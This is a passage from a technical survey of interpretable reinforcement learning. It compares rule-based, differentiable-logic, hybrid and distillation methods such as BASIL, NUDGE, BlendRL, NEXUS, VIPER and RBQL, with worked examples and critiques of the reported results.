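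*Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Bishop, Gallagher and Browne, 2022) presents two such systems and compares them with XCS. PPL-DL evolves rule lists. PPL-ST evolves unordered sets of rules and settles conflicts by *strength*, an idea from the 1990s system SAMUEL. In SAMUEL, a rule's strength is its average return minus the standard deviation of its return. A rule that averages 8 with a standard deviation of 2 has a strength of 6, so it loses to a rule that averages 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which has a strength of 6.5.

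SAMUEL gave the same credit to every rule active during a game. If the agent jumped pointlessly at the start and then won, the rule that caused the jump got full credit. Bishop and colleagues call this an odd design decision. In PPL-ST, they let a rule's predicted return vary across the states it covers, much as XCSF does.

The test was FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent has to cross ice to a goal and may slip in a direction it didn't choose. PPL-ST performed as well as PPL-DL or better, and it outperformed XCS when the ice was very slippery. Its rule sets could achieve higher returns than those of XCS with fewer rules, but required more computation. Slipping probably hurts XCS because the prediction target changes with where the agent lands, so even a rule that covers only one square keeps making prediction errors. The comparison included only classifier systems, so it doesn't show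 how they compare with neural networks.

BASIL, which searches for ordered lists of threshold rules, did face a neural network. It starts with 200 random policies, plays five games with each, and scores them by

$$\text{fitness} = \text{average return} - \lambda \times \text{number of facts in the rules}$$

where λ sets the price of complexity. The best policies become parents. A child may take the first few rules of one parent and the rest from the other, and random changes can then alter a threshold, swap an action, or add or remove a rule. BASIL also keeps an archive, a grid sorted by the number of rules and the average threshold, and stores the best policy found for each cell. This stops one successful type of policy from crowding out all the others.

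Shahnazari and colleagues compared BASIL with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values, on three standard control tasks. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a cart, in MountainCar it drives an underpowered car out of a valley, and in Acrobot it swings up a two-part pendulum. Higher returns are better, even when they are negative.

| Task | BASIL's policy | BASIL's return | DQN's return | Training time in seconds (BASIL / DQN) |
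|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 rule, 2 facts | 500.0 | 500.0 | under 4 / 63.4 |
| MountainCar | 5 rules, 7 facts | −88.7 | −108.2 | under 40 / 184.1 |
| Acrobot | 3 rules, 7 facts | −75.1 | −94.2 | under 90 / 508.6 |

The BASIL figures look excellent, but they come from single or "typical" runs. The DQN's return in MountainCar seems to have been recorded when it first passed the success threshold of −110, so it might have improved with more training. BASIL was faster only in wall-clock time. It played 5,000 games of CartPole (five generations of 200 policies, with five games each), while the DQN needed 360. The extra games make no difference in a simulator this fast, but they would matter a great deal on a real robot.

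The rules themselves are also worth a closer look. This is the MountainCar policy, where a positive velocity means that the car is moving right:

1. If the velocity is above 0, push right.
2. If the position is between 0.30 and 0.60 and the velocity is above −0.07, push left.
3. If the position is above 0.30, push right.
4. If the position is below 0.60, push left.
5. If the velocity is above −0.03, push right.
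6. Otherwise, push left.

Every position is either above 0.30 or below 0.60, so one of the first four rules always matches and the last two lines have no effect. Rule 3 could only act on a car far up the right-hand slope that was already rolling back at the game's speed limit of 0.07, which isn't physically possible there. Rules 2 and 4 both push left, so the policy pushes right when the car is moving right and pushes left otherwise.

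The first rule of the Acrobot policy requires the fourth reading to be below −4. In the standard version of the game, this reading is the sine of an angle, which can't go below −1, so the rule never matches. The third rule chooses the same action as the default. Only the second rule, which has two facts, affects what the policy does, although Shahnazari and colleagues describe each of the three rules as a distinct pattern of behaviour. BASIL found working policies that were simpler than the ones it printed, but its complexity penalty didn't remove the rules that had no effect, and people who read those rules took them for real explanations.

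### Giving candidate rules a weight

Differentiable logic uses gradient descent instead of random changes. A program first generates many candidate rules, and training then adjusts a weight for each, as in a neural network. Facts have degrees of truth here, so the rules need a soft "and" that doesn't jump from false to true. It typically multiplies the degrees of truth of its parts, so `enemy_near` at 0.9 and `has_key` at 0.2 give 0.18.

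Suppose there is one slot for a jumping rule, with three candidates for its condition. A softmax gives the candidates weights that start out equal and always add up to 1.

| Candidate condition for "jump" | Degree of truth | Weight | Direction of change if jumping paid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| `enemy_near` | 0.90 | 0.33 | +0.158 |
| `has_key` | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.076 |
| `enemy_near` and `has_key` | 0.18 | 0.33 | −0.082 |

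The score for jumping is the weighted average of the candidates' degrees of truth, about 0.43. If the agent jumps and gets more reward than expected, training raises this score. The last column gives the slope of the score with respect to the number behind each weight. This slope is the weight times the difference between that candidate's degree of truth and the average. The first candidate gains because it was truer than average, and the other two lose. After many games, one candidate should have nearly all the weight, and that candidate is the rule. Slopes can also be computed for the facts, through the "and", which is how GRAIL could train its facts from reward.

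*Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) was an early application of this approach to reinforcement learning. Its system, NLRL, generates candidate rules from templates that fix their general shape. It applies the rules repeatedly, so one rule can use the conclusion of another, and it can invent helper facts. These invented facts make the rules more powerful, but they come without names or definitions, so a person has to work out what they mean.

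The tasks were stacking, unstacking and placing four blocks, plus a small grid game with a cliff. The agent received a reward of 1 for finishing a block task and lost 0.02 for every step before that. It was given facts about which block was on which, which blocks were on top, which object was the floor and, in the placing task, what the goal was. Jiang and Luo also wrote by hand the steps that turn states into facts and scores into actions. They report near-optimal returns and good results on new starting positions and problem sizes. Hazra and De Raedt's later tests, described above, were less favourable to NLRL.

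The way Jiang and Luo turn action scores into probabilities turned out to be crucial. When the scores add up to less than 1, the agent shares the remainder equally among all the actions. If jumping scores 0.09 and walking 0.01, the remaining 0.90 is split between them, so the agent jumps only 54% of the time. To act decisively, it needs a score for jumping close to 1, and this pushes the weights towards a clear choice during training. If each score were simply divided by the total, the agent would already jump 90% of the time, and there would be little to gain from raising the weights further. Jiang and Luo found that this simpler method led to "tricky policies" in practice.

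Templates become unmanageable as the number of objects and relations grows. NUDGE gets around this by training an ordinary neural agent first and using it as a guide. The search begins with very general rules and makes each one more specific by adding a fact. It then checks how closely a policy with only that rule would agree with the neural agent across a sample of states. Only the best candidates survive. NUDGE then forgets how good they seemed, gives them random weights, and trains the weights from reward. A neural critic estimates returns during this stage to reduce noise in the training signal, but it has no direct say in the agent's actions. (Researchers have also put the value estimates themselves into rules.)

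The guide saves a lot of searching, but it also limits which rules NUDGE can find. If the neural agent never learned to jump over enemies, R1 would probably score too low to become a candidate, and later training on reward could not add it. NUDGE also needs object positions and hand-written functions for its facts. Given those, the rules determine every action, although a person reading the rules still has to consider their weights.

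Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, handle the growth in candidate rules differently, by putting weights on individual facts instead of on complete rules. With 30 facts, weighing every pair takes 435 weights, but choosing the first and second fact separately takes only 60. They report that their method scales much better than earlier ones and that its final solutions are fully interpretable.

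The simplest way to extract plain rules after training is to keep the candidate with the highest weight in each slot and discard the rest. This effectively rounds the top weight to 1, which hardly matters if the weight is 0.99. If it is 0.55, the extracted rules describe a different policy from the one that earned the reward. Neural DNF-MT, a later system, turns its trained weights into a logic program that people can edit.

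### Sharing the decision with a network

A policy can get long when its rules choose every movement. NUDGE's policy for the underwater game Seaquest has 16 rules with 46 facts, and several of them only line up a shot. Aiming is easy for a network to learn and nobody needs it explained, so it makes sense to give that part to a network and use rules for the rest.

*BlendRL* (2024) mixes two complete policies, one made of rules and one neural:

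$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta(s)\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid s) + (1 - \beta(s))\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid s)$$

The agent also learns the network's share, β, which can differ from state to state. Suppose β is 0.8, the rules give jumping a probability of 100%, and the network gives it only 10%. The agent then jumps 28% of the time, so it usually does something other than jump, despite the rules.

In one of the games in *BlendRL*, the agent relied mostly on its rules early in training and gradually shifted towards the network, which shot enemies more accurately. The rules therefore explained less of the behaviour as the agent improved. Nothing in the design prevents the network's weight, β, from reaching 1, at which point the rules would have no effect on the agent's actions. Anyone who publishes the rules of such an agent should also publish β.

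Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, divide the work by level instead. In their system, NEXUS, rules choose a skill, such as surfacing or rescuing divers, and a neural network for that skill chooses the movement. The rules choose again at every step. For Seaquest, they fit into a short list:

1. If oxygen is low or the agent has collected all the divers, surface.
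2. If an enemy is close, fight.
3. If a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

Each skill has its own written reward, so a reader can tell which skill is active and what its network was trained to do, but not how the network does it. All the networks learn from the same games, including the steps where another skill was in control. The rules need three checks per decision on average, compared with 23.56 for NUDGE. That comparison is a little unfair to NUDGE because it doesn't count the networks, which do most of what NUDGE's extra rules do. Emunds and colleagues also say that exactly one condition holds at a time, which is true only because the rules are checked in order. For example, "If a diver is available, rescue it" applies only when no enemy is close, there is enough oxygen, and there are divers left to collect.

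A second version of NEXUS drops the order. Its rules only determine which skills are allowed, and a learned value function picks one of them. In Seaquest, the agent spent about 20% of its steps rescuing divers, which was 30% of the steps on which the rules allowed it. Rescuing must therefore have been allowed on about two-thirds of all steps, and the agent had at least two options on each of those because fighting is always allowed. The rules alone determined the skill on at most about a third of the steps. When Emunds and colleagues replaced the learned choice with a random one, the returns fell noticeably.

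They also ran the main systems on the same versions of two Atari games and supplied the object positions. PPO and PQN are standard neural methods.

| System | Seaquest: score | Seaquest: divers | Kangaroo: score | Kangaroo: level completion | Seaquest without enemies: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 550 | 33% | 0 |
| PQN | 1361 | 4.8 | 950 | 47% | 0 |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 1522 | 110% | 113 |
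| BlendRL | 2139 | 15.8 | 1956 | 102% | 24,756 |
| NEXUS, network chooses the skill | 2101 | 9.2 | 1889 | 71% | 0 |
| NEXUS, rules choose the skill | 2229 | 12.4 | 1030 | 84% | 9417 |
| NEXUS, rules narrow the choice | 2186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% | 2483 |

(Values above 100% presumably mean that the agent carried on past the first level.)

Comparing the three versions of NEXUS helps separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the skills. In ordinary Seaquest, all three score about the same, so the gain over PPO and PQN probably comes from splitting the game into skills with their own rewards. The rules matter when the game changes. With the enemies removed, the version with a neural chooser scores nothing, while the version with fixed rules keeps collecting divers and surfacing. Fixed rules don't always preserve performance, though. In Kangaroo, removing the threats reduced the fixed-rule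 version's level completion from 84% to 52%.

Many of these scores are very noisy. BlendRL's score of 24,756 has a standard deviation of 29,438, and its Seaquest score of 2,139 has a standard deviation of 1,636. Scores also vary a lot between papers. Shindo and colleagues, for example, reported 4,706 for BlendRL in Seaquest. NUDGE's performance is hard to summarize because it beats both neural baselines in Kangaroo but barely scores in Seaquest.

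NUDGE and BlendRL depend on detailed hand-written facts. Emunds and colleagues think these facts explain much of the two methods' success in the simplified games. GPT-4o, a large language model, drafted NEXUS's skills, their rewards and the rules from the game's manual, and the researchers then revised them. For Seaquest they cut one of the four skills, rewrote the reward for fighting, set the distance at which an enemy counts as close, and changed the order of the rules. Only the networks learned from reward, by playing the game, so NEXUS is good evidence that rules can steer a learned agent, but not that an agent can learn such rules.

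*Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a much larger role. Its system, RBRL, allocates scarce resources, such as public heat warnings or wireless monitors for new mothers. At each step, a language model reads a description of the situation and proposes five rules. One of the heat rules is to warn the public once the heat index passes 105 °F, if at least three warnings are left. A small neural policy, trained from reward, picks one of the five rules. The language model then turns that rule into an action and writes an explanation.

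The reward combines the task reward with a second reward based on the language model's answers to three yes-or-no questions about the rule, such as whether someone could work out the best action from it. Without this second reward, the task reward stayed about the same but the rules became vaguer, so the task reward alone did not encourage informative rules. The model always answered "yes" to the third question, whether the rule fits the action. Either its actions always followed its rules or, perhaps more likely, it evaluates its own output leniently.

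After 2,000 steps of training, RBRL did better than PPO in all three test environments. PPO with 100,000 steps overtook it in the two monitoring tasks but not in the heat task. The comparison at 2,000 steps favours RBRL because the language model already contains the information that heat is dangerous, which PPO has to learn during training. RBRL also did better than a version in which the language model wrote and followed its own rule with no learned selection, so the training did help. Each result comes from only three training runs.

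Very little of RBRL's decision can be inspected. A person can read the rule but can't see why the model proposed those five or why the network picked that one, and the model could still apply the rule wrongly. RBRL also has no lasting set of rules. The agent may warn above 105 °F today and choose a rule with a different limit tomorrow, so someone who has read every rule so far still can't say for certain what it will do next. Each rule justifies only a single decision, which isn't enough for someone who wants to check a policy before using it.

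### Signs that the learning has failed

The easiest problem to spot is a weight that never settles near 0 or 1. Suppose the key-and-door agent has only one slot for going right, but needs to go right both to carry the key to the door (R3) and to fetch the key when it lies to the right. Training might leave R3 with a weight of 0.6 and the fetching rule with 0.4. This agent plays reasonably well, since going right gets some score in both situations. But it needs both rules, so the solution is to add a second slot rather than keep training in the hope that one weight will reach 1.

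If someone rounds the weights anyway, R3 remains but the fetching rule is lost, so the agent never deliberately walks right to fetch a key. If the key lies to the right in half of all games, and the agent used to win every game, its average return falls by about half. The remaining rules are short, sensible and correct, so a reader can detect the loss only by comparing the returns before and after rounding on the same games. If a paper prints the rounded rules but reports the return of the weighted policy, that return does not apply to the printed rules.

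Growing rule sets are harder to judge because a difficult game may need many rules. In XCS, copies of a rule count toward the population limit. When an accurate general rule absorbs a more specific one, XCS counts the specific one as another copy of the general rule, so the number of different rules should eventually fall in a successful run. If that number stays near the limit, XCS hasn't found any general rules. Pittsburgh-style systems tend to accumulate useless rules when the size of the rule set isn't fixed, so Bishop and colleagues fixed it in advance. This stops the growth, but if the set is too small, some states may match no rule, and their systems then have no action to take.

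A policy may also be long because it contains redundant tests. Emunds and colleagues show a decision tree for the game Pong, from an earlier system called SCoBots, in which several tests lead to the same action whatever their result. A program can remove such tests without changing the agent's behaviour, and it could have cut BASIL's MountainCar policy to a single rule and a default. If the policy keeps growing even after this clean-up but the return has stopped rising, the agent is probably memorising situations one by one, likely because a fact is missing.

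## Extracting rules from a trained network

Anyone who can run a neural network that already plays well can record its actions in as many states as they like, then fit rules to those records. Researchers call this *distillation*, which means training a simple, readable policy to imitate a trained network. The network doesn't change, so it loses no performance, but there are now two policies, and the rules describe the network accurately only where the two agree. *Fidelity* measures how often the extracted rules choose the same action as the network.

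### Why one recording isn't enough

Rules often play badly when they are fitted only to a recording of the network's own play, in which each state is stored with the action the network took. Suppose the network in the key-and-door game always jumps when the enemy is 40 pixels away. The recording then contains hardly any states with an enemy at 10 pixels. Rules fitted to it might jump slightly late, leaving the agent right in front of the enemy, where the recording has no example of what to do. The rules' next action is then right only by chance, and another mistake takes the agent even further from the recorded states. The rules could match the network in 99% of the recorded states and still lose most games.

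Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, shows this in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft softly. The network's average return was 221. Rules fitted to a single recording crashed the lander at every level of detail he tried, with returns between −467 and −240, even though the more detailed rules agreed with the network more often on states the network itself visited.

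DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm from 2011, solves much of this problem with a loop:

1. Run the network and record each state with the network's action.
2. Fit rules to the recording.
3. Run the rules and collect the states they reach.
4. Ask the network which action it would take in each of those states.
5. Add the answers to the recording, refit the rules, and go back to step 3.

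With this loop, the most detailed LunarLander rules reached a return of 155. The loop also helped in CartPole but made little difference in Acrobot, where the agent can easily recover from a small mistake. One weakness is that the states in step 4 may be as unfamiliar to the network as they are to the rules. The network still outputs an action for these states, and if that action is bad, the rules will imitate it.

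### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although some matter much more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which fits decision trees in a similar loop but concentrates on the states where a wrong action would be expensive. It gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

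where *V*(*s*) is the return the network expects from state *s* if it follows its own policy, and the second term is the value of the worst action available. As *MAVIPER* (2022) explains, VIPER then resamples the recorded states according to these weights and fits the next tree to the sample. At the end, it keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

When the agent has the key and is two steps from the door, going right is worth 9 and the worst action, going left, is worth 7.29, so the state's weight is the difference, 1.71. If an enemy stands in the way, jumping over it is worth 8.1 and walking into it ends the game with no reward, so the weight is 8.1. The state with the enemy therefore appears in the sample nearly five times as often as the first. A tree too small to get every state right will thus tend to choose the right action when the enemy is there.

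Calculating the weight requires action values, which some networks don't estimate. If a network outputs only action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithms of those probabilities instead.

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are significantly smaller than DAgger's, although other trees can offer a better trade-off between size and performance. A more basic limit is that VIPER can only approximate the network it starts from. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, point out that if a decision tree is a poor approximation of the network, the resulting policy performs poorly too. A different tree might have played well, but VIPER isn't looking for it. (Later extraction systems, including INTERPRETER and LEGIBLE, aim at rules that people can then correct.)

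### Letting a rule choose between equally good actions

Networks often rate two actions almost equally. If the recording keeps only one of them, reproducing that arbitrary choice takes extra rules that have no effect on the return. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) instead records a set of acceptable actions for each state, namely those whose probability is at least 90% of the highest one. If the network gives jumping 0.45, going right 0.42 and standing still 0.13, the threshold is 0.405, so a rule may choose either jumping or going right.

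A 20 × 20 grid illustrates the idea. The agent has to reach the top right corner, and in most squares, going up and going right are equally good. An ordinary rule learner, given one of the two actions at random, divided the grid into several regions. The set-valued version needed only two rules: go right until the last column, then go up. These rules did not account for a patch of mud near the middle that costs 10 points to enter. A second stage replaced the first rule with six narrower rules that steer the agent around the mud.

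The same thing happened on a larger scale in a Mario game. The network received 2,400 inputs describing the 10 × 10 grid of squares around Mario. The method produced ten rules from 50 recorded games, to be checked in order. One rule is to go right if there is a brick at one position and a red coin at another. Seven of the ten make Mario jump. Jumping was usually the network's best action, so the ten rules imitated the network fairly well, but they played badly because Mario also has to move right to finish the level.

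To refine the rules, Coppens and colleagues let the network play again and recorded every state where the rules gave a different action. They assigned each of these states to the rule responsible and refitted that rule with the new examples. The refined rules achieved about the same return as the network over 50 games. However, one refined rule has seven conditions, including three about what is *not* at a single position. The ten short rules give an overview of the network's behaviour, but the longer refined rules are the ones that achieved the good return.

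Coppens and colleagues suggest that the 90% threshold could also apply directly to action values, but this would be risky because an action's value assumes that the agent plays well afterwards. In the key-and-door game, with γ at 0.9, standing still for one step delays the reward by one step, which multiplies the return by exactly 0.9. Standing still would therefore pass the threshold in every state on the way to the door. The rule "If `has_key`, stand still" would be acceptable, but an agent that followed it would never reach the door.

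### Rules from execution traces

Two studies from July 2026 extract rules as logic programs. Garrido-Merchán's rules are meant to choose actions in place of the network. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to study how an agent's behaviour develops during training.

Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that account for a set of examples. Here, each example is one step of a game, described by the facts that held, the action the agent took, and the actions it could have taken but didn't. A program called ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. Veronese and colleagues did this at many points during training and compared the results with four metrics.

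| Metric | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | Of the steps on which the agent took an action, the share on which the rules also give that action | Steps on which the rules give the action but the agent did something else |
| Feature coverage | The share of all the facts written in the rules' conditions that are a particular fact | How often the rules containing that fact apply |
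| Syntactic distance | For one action, 1 minus the share of conditions that appear in both of two rule sets | Near misses: "within 40 pixels" and "within 41 pixels" count as entirely different |
| Semantic distance | In one state, 1 minus the share of actions that both rule sets give, out of all those that either gives | Whether either rule set matches the network |

If one rule set gives only jumping in a state and another gives both jumping and going right, they share one of two actions, so their semantic distance in that state is 0.5.

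Activation rate measures how often the rules give an action when the agent takes it. It can easily be mistaken for fidelity, but it ignores steps where the rules give an action the agent doesn't take. If the agent jumps on 10 steps and the rules give jumping on 8 of them, the activation rate for jumping is 80%, even if the rules also give jumping on all the steps where the agent doesn't jump. A rule set that gave every action in every state would score 100%, but it couldn't be used to predict which action the agent would take.

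The main test was RWARE, a simulated warehouse in which two robots fetch requested shelves. The method described one robot's behaviour with ten rules, such as "go forward if you are carrying nothing and there is a requested shelf at most one square to the north". The rules' activation rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The paper defines this rate as a sum over the actions, which makes it hard to interpret, but even if it is an average, most of the time the rules don't give the robots' action.

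The rate for loading a shelf rose a lot during training, while the rates for moving and turning stayed nearly flat. Veronese and colleagues think movement is harder to capture because a robot can replace one movement with others, for example a right turn with three left turns. Another possible cause is that the list of facts includes the direction of each shelf but not the direction the robot is facing. If "north" means north on the map, no rule can determine which way to turn. In Simple Adversary, a game where two agents guard a landmark from a third, each action moves the agent directly in one direction, and the rates for movement were significantly higher.

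The loading rules also held up best when Veronese and colleagues compared them with traces from larger and harder warehouses. These comparisons only checked the rules against what trained agents did. Veronese and colleagues report no returns for the rules, so it's unclear how well a robot following them would perform.

### Rules as a Prolog program

Garrido-Merchán starts from networks trained with PPO and writes the extracted rules as an ordered list in Prolog, a logic programming language, so the list can run as the policy. His simplest task, KeyDoor, has two rooms, and the agent must fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. KeyDoor has only 16,944 reachable states, so he could query the network for its action in each one and didn't need the loop.

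For a fully trained network, six rules were enough to achieve the best possible return, 0.812, in all 15 training runs. The network's own preferred actions achieved about 0.74. The rules were too simple to reproduce the network's occasional mistakes.

When Garrido-Merchán stopped the training early, the extracted rules were much worse, averaging a return of 0.60. A program then tried small edits, such as adding, deleting or reordering rules, and kept only those that raised the return. After at most two edits, 14 of the 15 lists reached the optimum and the other reached 0.811. (The paper's abstract claims the optimum for all 15.) He also asked the language model Claude to find the fault in three of the weak lists. Claude identified an unnecessary condition about the door in the rule for walking to the key, which left the agent stranded beside the door without the key. Claude's four edits brought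 all three lists to the optimum.

The edited lists are better policies than the network, but they agreed with it only about 71% of the time, so they are not a reliable description of what it does.

In the larger tasks, Garrido-Merchán used DAgger's loop. These are typical results on the tasks the networks trained for:

| Task | Number of rules | Fidelity | Return of the rules | Return of the network |
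|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyDoor, fully trained network | 6 | 95% | 0.812 | 0.74 |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 grid | 9 | 91% | 0.950 | 0.966 |
| CartPole, coarse thresholds | 9 | about 90% | about 210 | 490 |
| CartPole, fine thresholds | about 120 | over 95% | 480 | 490 |
| Acrobot, fine thresholds | about 85 | over 95% | −84.7 | −84.3 |
| LunarLander, fine thresholds | about 300 | 78% | 155 | 221 |

The DoorKey rules also worked on grids of other sizes, with a return of 0.988 on a 16 × 16 grid. Decision trees built from absolute coordinates had more than 350 leaves and scored zero on every new size. Trees built from the same facts transferred as well as the rules did, so the facts explain the transfer. One of them, `nav`, searches for the shortest path and returns the next step. The nine rules are short partly because `nav` does all the navigation, and they don't describe how the network finds its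 way.

One of the printed DoorKey lists seems to have a fault that a reader can find without running the rules. The rule "if facing the door, toggle it" comes before the rule for walking to the key. Toggling a locked door without the key does nothing, so an agent that faced the door before it had the key would keep toggling forever. This must be rare, because the average return is high.

Rule lists did less well where the state consists of only a few physical readings. In both CartPole and Acrobot, ordinary decision trees beat the lists in all 15 training runs, although the paper calls the Acrobot result a match. Trees fitted with a VIPER-style weighting did no better than trees without it. In CartPole, the weighted trees beat the lists by 76.2 points and the unweighted trees by 78.5. This isn't a fair test of VIPER, though, because PPO has no action values and Garrido-Merchán had to use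 the gap between the network's two highest action scores instead.

### What 98% fidelity means over a whole run

A fidelity of 98% sounds like near-perfect agreement. But if the rules match the network with a probability of 0.98 on each step, and the errors are independent, the probability that they match on all 200 steps of a run is

$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$$

Only about 1.8% of runs have no disagreements, and the average run has four. Fidelity would have to be about 99.65% for a run to have a 50% chance of no disagreements.

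Real errors aren't independent. Suppose the rules are wrong only when a second enemy appears, which happens in one game out of ten and affects 40 of that game's 200 steps. Fidelity is still 98%, but 90% of games have no disagreement. One error can also lead to others, as in LunarLander. Fidelity measured on the states the network visits then overestimates how closely the rules will match the network.

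How much return the disagreements cost is a separate matter. CartPole's nine coarse rules and DoorKey's nine rules have almost the same fidelity, but the CartPole rules lose more than half of the network's return and the DoorKey rules lose less than 2%. Garrido-Merchán uses an exact formula for the difference:

$$J_{\text{network}} - J_{\text{rules}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\,A(s)$$

*J* is a policy's average return, and *d*(*s*) is the share of its time that the network spends in state *s*, with later steps discounted. *A*(*s*) is how much the agent would gain by taking the network's action once in that state and following the rules afterwards. It is zero where the network and the rules choose the same action or different but equally good ones, so disagreements between equally good actions don't lower the return. In KeyDoor with a fully trained network, *A*(*s*) was never above zero,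 which is why the rules could disagree with the network on 5% of steps and still get a higher return.

Fidelity alone gives a much weaker guarantee. If we know only that the rules disagree with the network on 5% of steps, the worst-case formula for KeyDoor bounds the loss at about 990, although no policy can earn more than 1 in that game.

Rules can earn the same return as the network they were extracted from and still behave differently. In the muddy grid, an agent that goes right and then up earns the same return as one that goes up and then right, provided both avoid the mud. Averages can also hide different failures. Suppose the network loses 5% of its games, all on levels with two enemies, and the rules lose 5%, all on levels with high ledges. Their average returns could be identical, but someone who used the rules to predict which levels the network would lose would be wrong every time.

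### Describing single neurons with formulas

All these methods use only the network's outputs and ignore what happens inside it. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) instead describes individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, with logical formulas over named facts.

They first run the network on 10,000 states and count a neuron as active whenever its output is above zero. They then look for a formula that is true in the same states. The match between a neuron and a formula is the Jaccard score:

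$$J = \frac{\text{states where the neuron is active and the formula is true}}{\text{states where at least one of these holds}}$$

If the neuron is active in 300 states, the formula is true in 250, and both hold in 220, the Jaccard score is 220/330, or about 0.67. Counting agreements would be misleading for neurons that are rarely active. A neuron active in 6% of states agrees 94% of the time with a formula that is never true, but their Jaccard score is 0.

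The search starts with single facts and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". It keeps the ten best formulas in each round and stops at a length of five. These are some of the results for a network that estimates action values in Blackjack:

| Neuron | Formula | Jaccard score | Weight for sticking | Weight for taking a card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | The player's total is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.371 | 0.157 |
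| 13 | The player's total is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.811 | −0.352 |
| 17 | The dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.195 | −0.083 |

The network multiplies a neuron's output by these weights and adds the results to the two action values, much as a rule ensemble does. When the player has 20 and the dealer shows 9, neuron 28 outputs 2.044, which adds about 0.76 to the value of sticking and 0.32 to the value of taking a card. Both values rise, which makes sense because 20 is a good hand whatever the player does next. The neuron's formula is therefore part of a value estimate, and a reader would need all the neurons and their weights to get the policy.

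The formulas can also be easy to misread. Jiang and colleagues print the formula for neuron 60 without brackets, as "no ace and 20 or 21 and dealer shows 10", and explain it as a total of 20 or 21, without an ace, against a dealer's 10. But "and" conventionally binds more tightly than "or", so as printed, a total of 20 without an ace is enough, whatever the dealer shows. With a Jaccard score of only 0.60, perhaps neither reading describes the neuron very well.

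To check their formulas, Jiang and colleagues changed states to make a formula false. When they lowered the player's total from 20 to 14, neuron 28 switched off and the network changed from sticking to taking a card. They report three such tests in Blackjack and one in LunarLander, and all four came out as expected. This is good evidence that the formulas predict when the neurons are active, at least in those states. It is weaker evidence that the neurons caused the change of action, because changing the total also affects many other neurons. A more direct test would switch off only neuron 28 and keep the cards the same.

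## Explaining a learned value and a decision with rules

In the Blackjack network that Jiang and colleagues studied, each neuron adds a number to the value of each action, and a formula describes, with varying accuracy, when the neuron is active. An agent can instead learn its action values as sums of rules from the start. A person then reads the same rules that the agent uses to calculate its values, so no extraction is needed and fidelity is perfect. The values can still be wrong, and people can misread the rules.

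### Values as sums of rules

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, give each action its own rule ensemble:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_{a,i}\,\phi_{a,i}(s)$$

Here φ is 1 if the rule's condition holds in state *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and β is the weight the rule adds when it applies. Each condition consists of one or more threshold tests, such as "the player's total is at least 20". The agent takes the action with the highest sum. RBQL, the method's name in the results table, stands for rule-based Q-learning.

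The key-and-door agent could have these values. The weights are invented, and the example omits the option of standing still. A square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

- Q(jump) = 2 + 5 [`enemy_near`]
- Q(right) = 3 + 4 [`has_key` and `door_right`] − 6 [`enemy_near`]
- Q(left) = 0.5 + 5 [`key_left` and not `has_key`]

Suppose the agent has the key, the door is to its right and an enemy is near. Jumping is worth 7, going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 0.5, so the agent jumps.

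A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why this action rather than that one?" With additive rules, it takes only subtraction:

| | Jump | Right | Jump's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| `enemy_near` | 5 | −6 | +11 |
| `has_key` and `door_right` | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Total | 7 | 1 | +6 |

The agent jumps because of the enemy and despite the door. Without the enemy, going right would beat jumping by 7 to 2. More than half of the enemy's effect comes from a rule about going right, so someone who looked only at the rules for jumping would miss that part. The explanation also depends on which alternative jumping is compared with. Jumping leads going left by 6.5, of which 1.5 comes from the constants and 5 from the enemy, and the door doesn't affect this comparison.

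### Fitting the rules to returns

RBQL learns in much the same way as a deep Q-network, but with rules in place of the network:

1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one. It stores each step in a memory.
2. It draws a random sample of stored steps and calculates a target for each one, which is the reward plus γ times the highest action value in the next state. An older, frozen copy of the rules supplies that value, so the targets don't shift every time the rules change.
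3. For each action, it fits that action's rules to the targets of the steps on which it took the action. The first time, it builds a fixed number of rules from nothing.
4. After that, it improves the rules by replacement. It deletes the rule with the smallest weight (ignoring the sign), refits the others, adds the most useful new condition it can find, and refits all the weights. It keeps the change only if the error falls, and repeats until there is no more improvement or it reaches a limit.
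5. Every so often, it updates the frozen copy.

Suppose the agent has the key, the door is to the right and no enemy is near. The agent goes right and gets no reward, and then an enemy comes close. Jumping has the highest value in the new state, 7, so with γ at 0.9 the target is 6.3. The rules had predicted 7 for going right, so this step will tend to lower that prediction.

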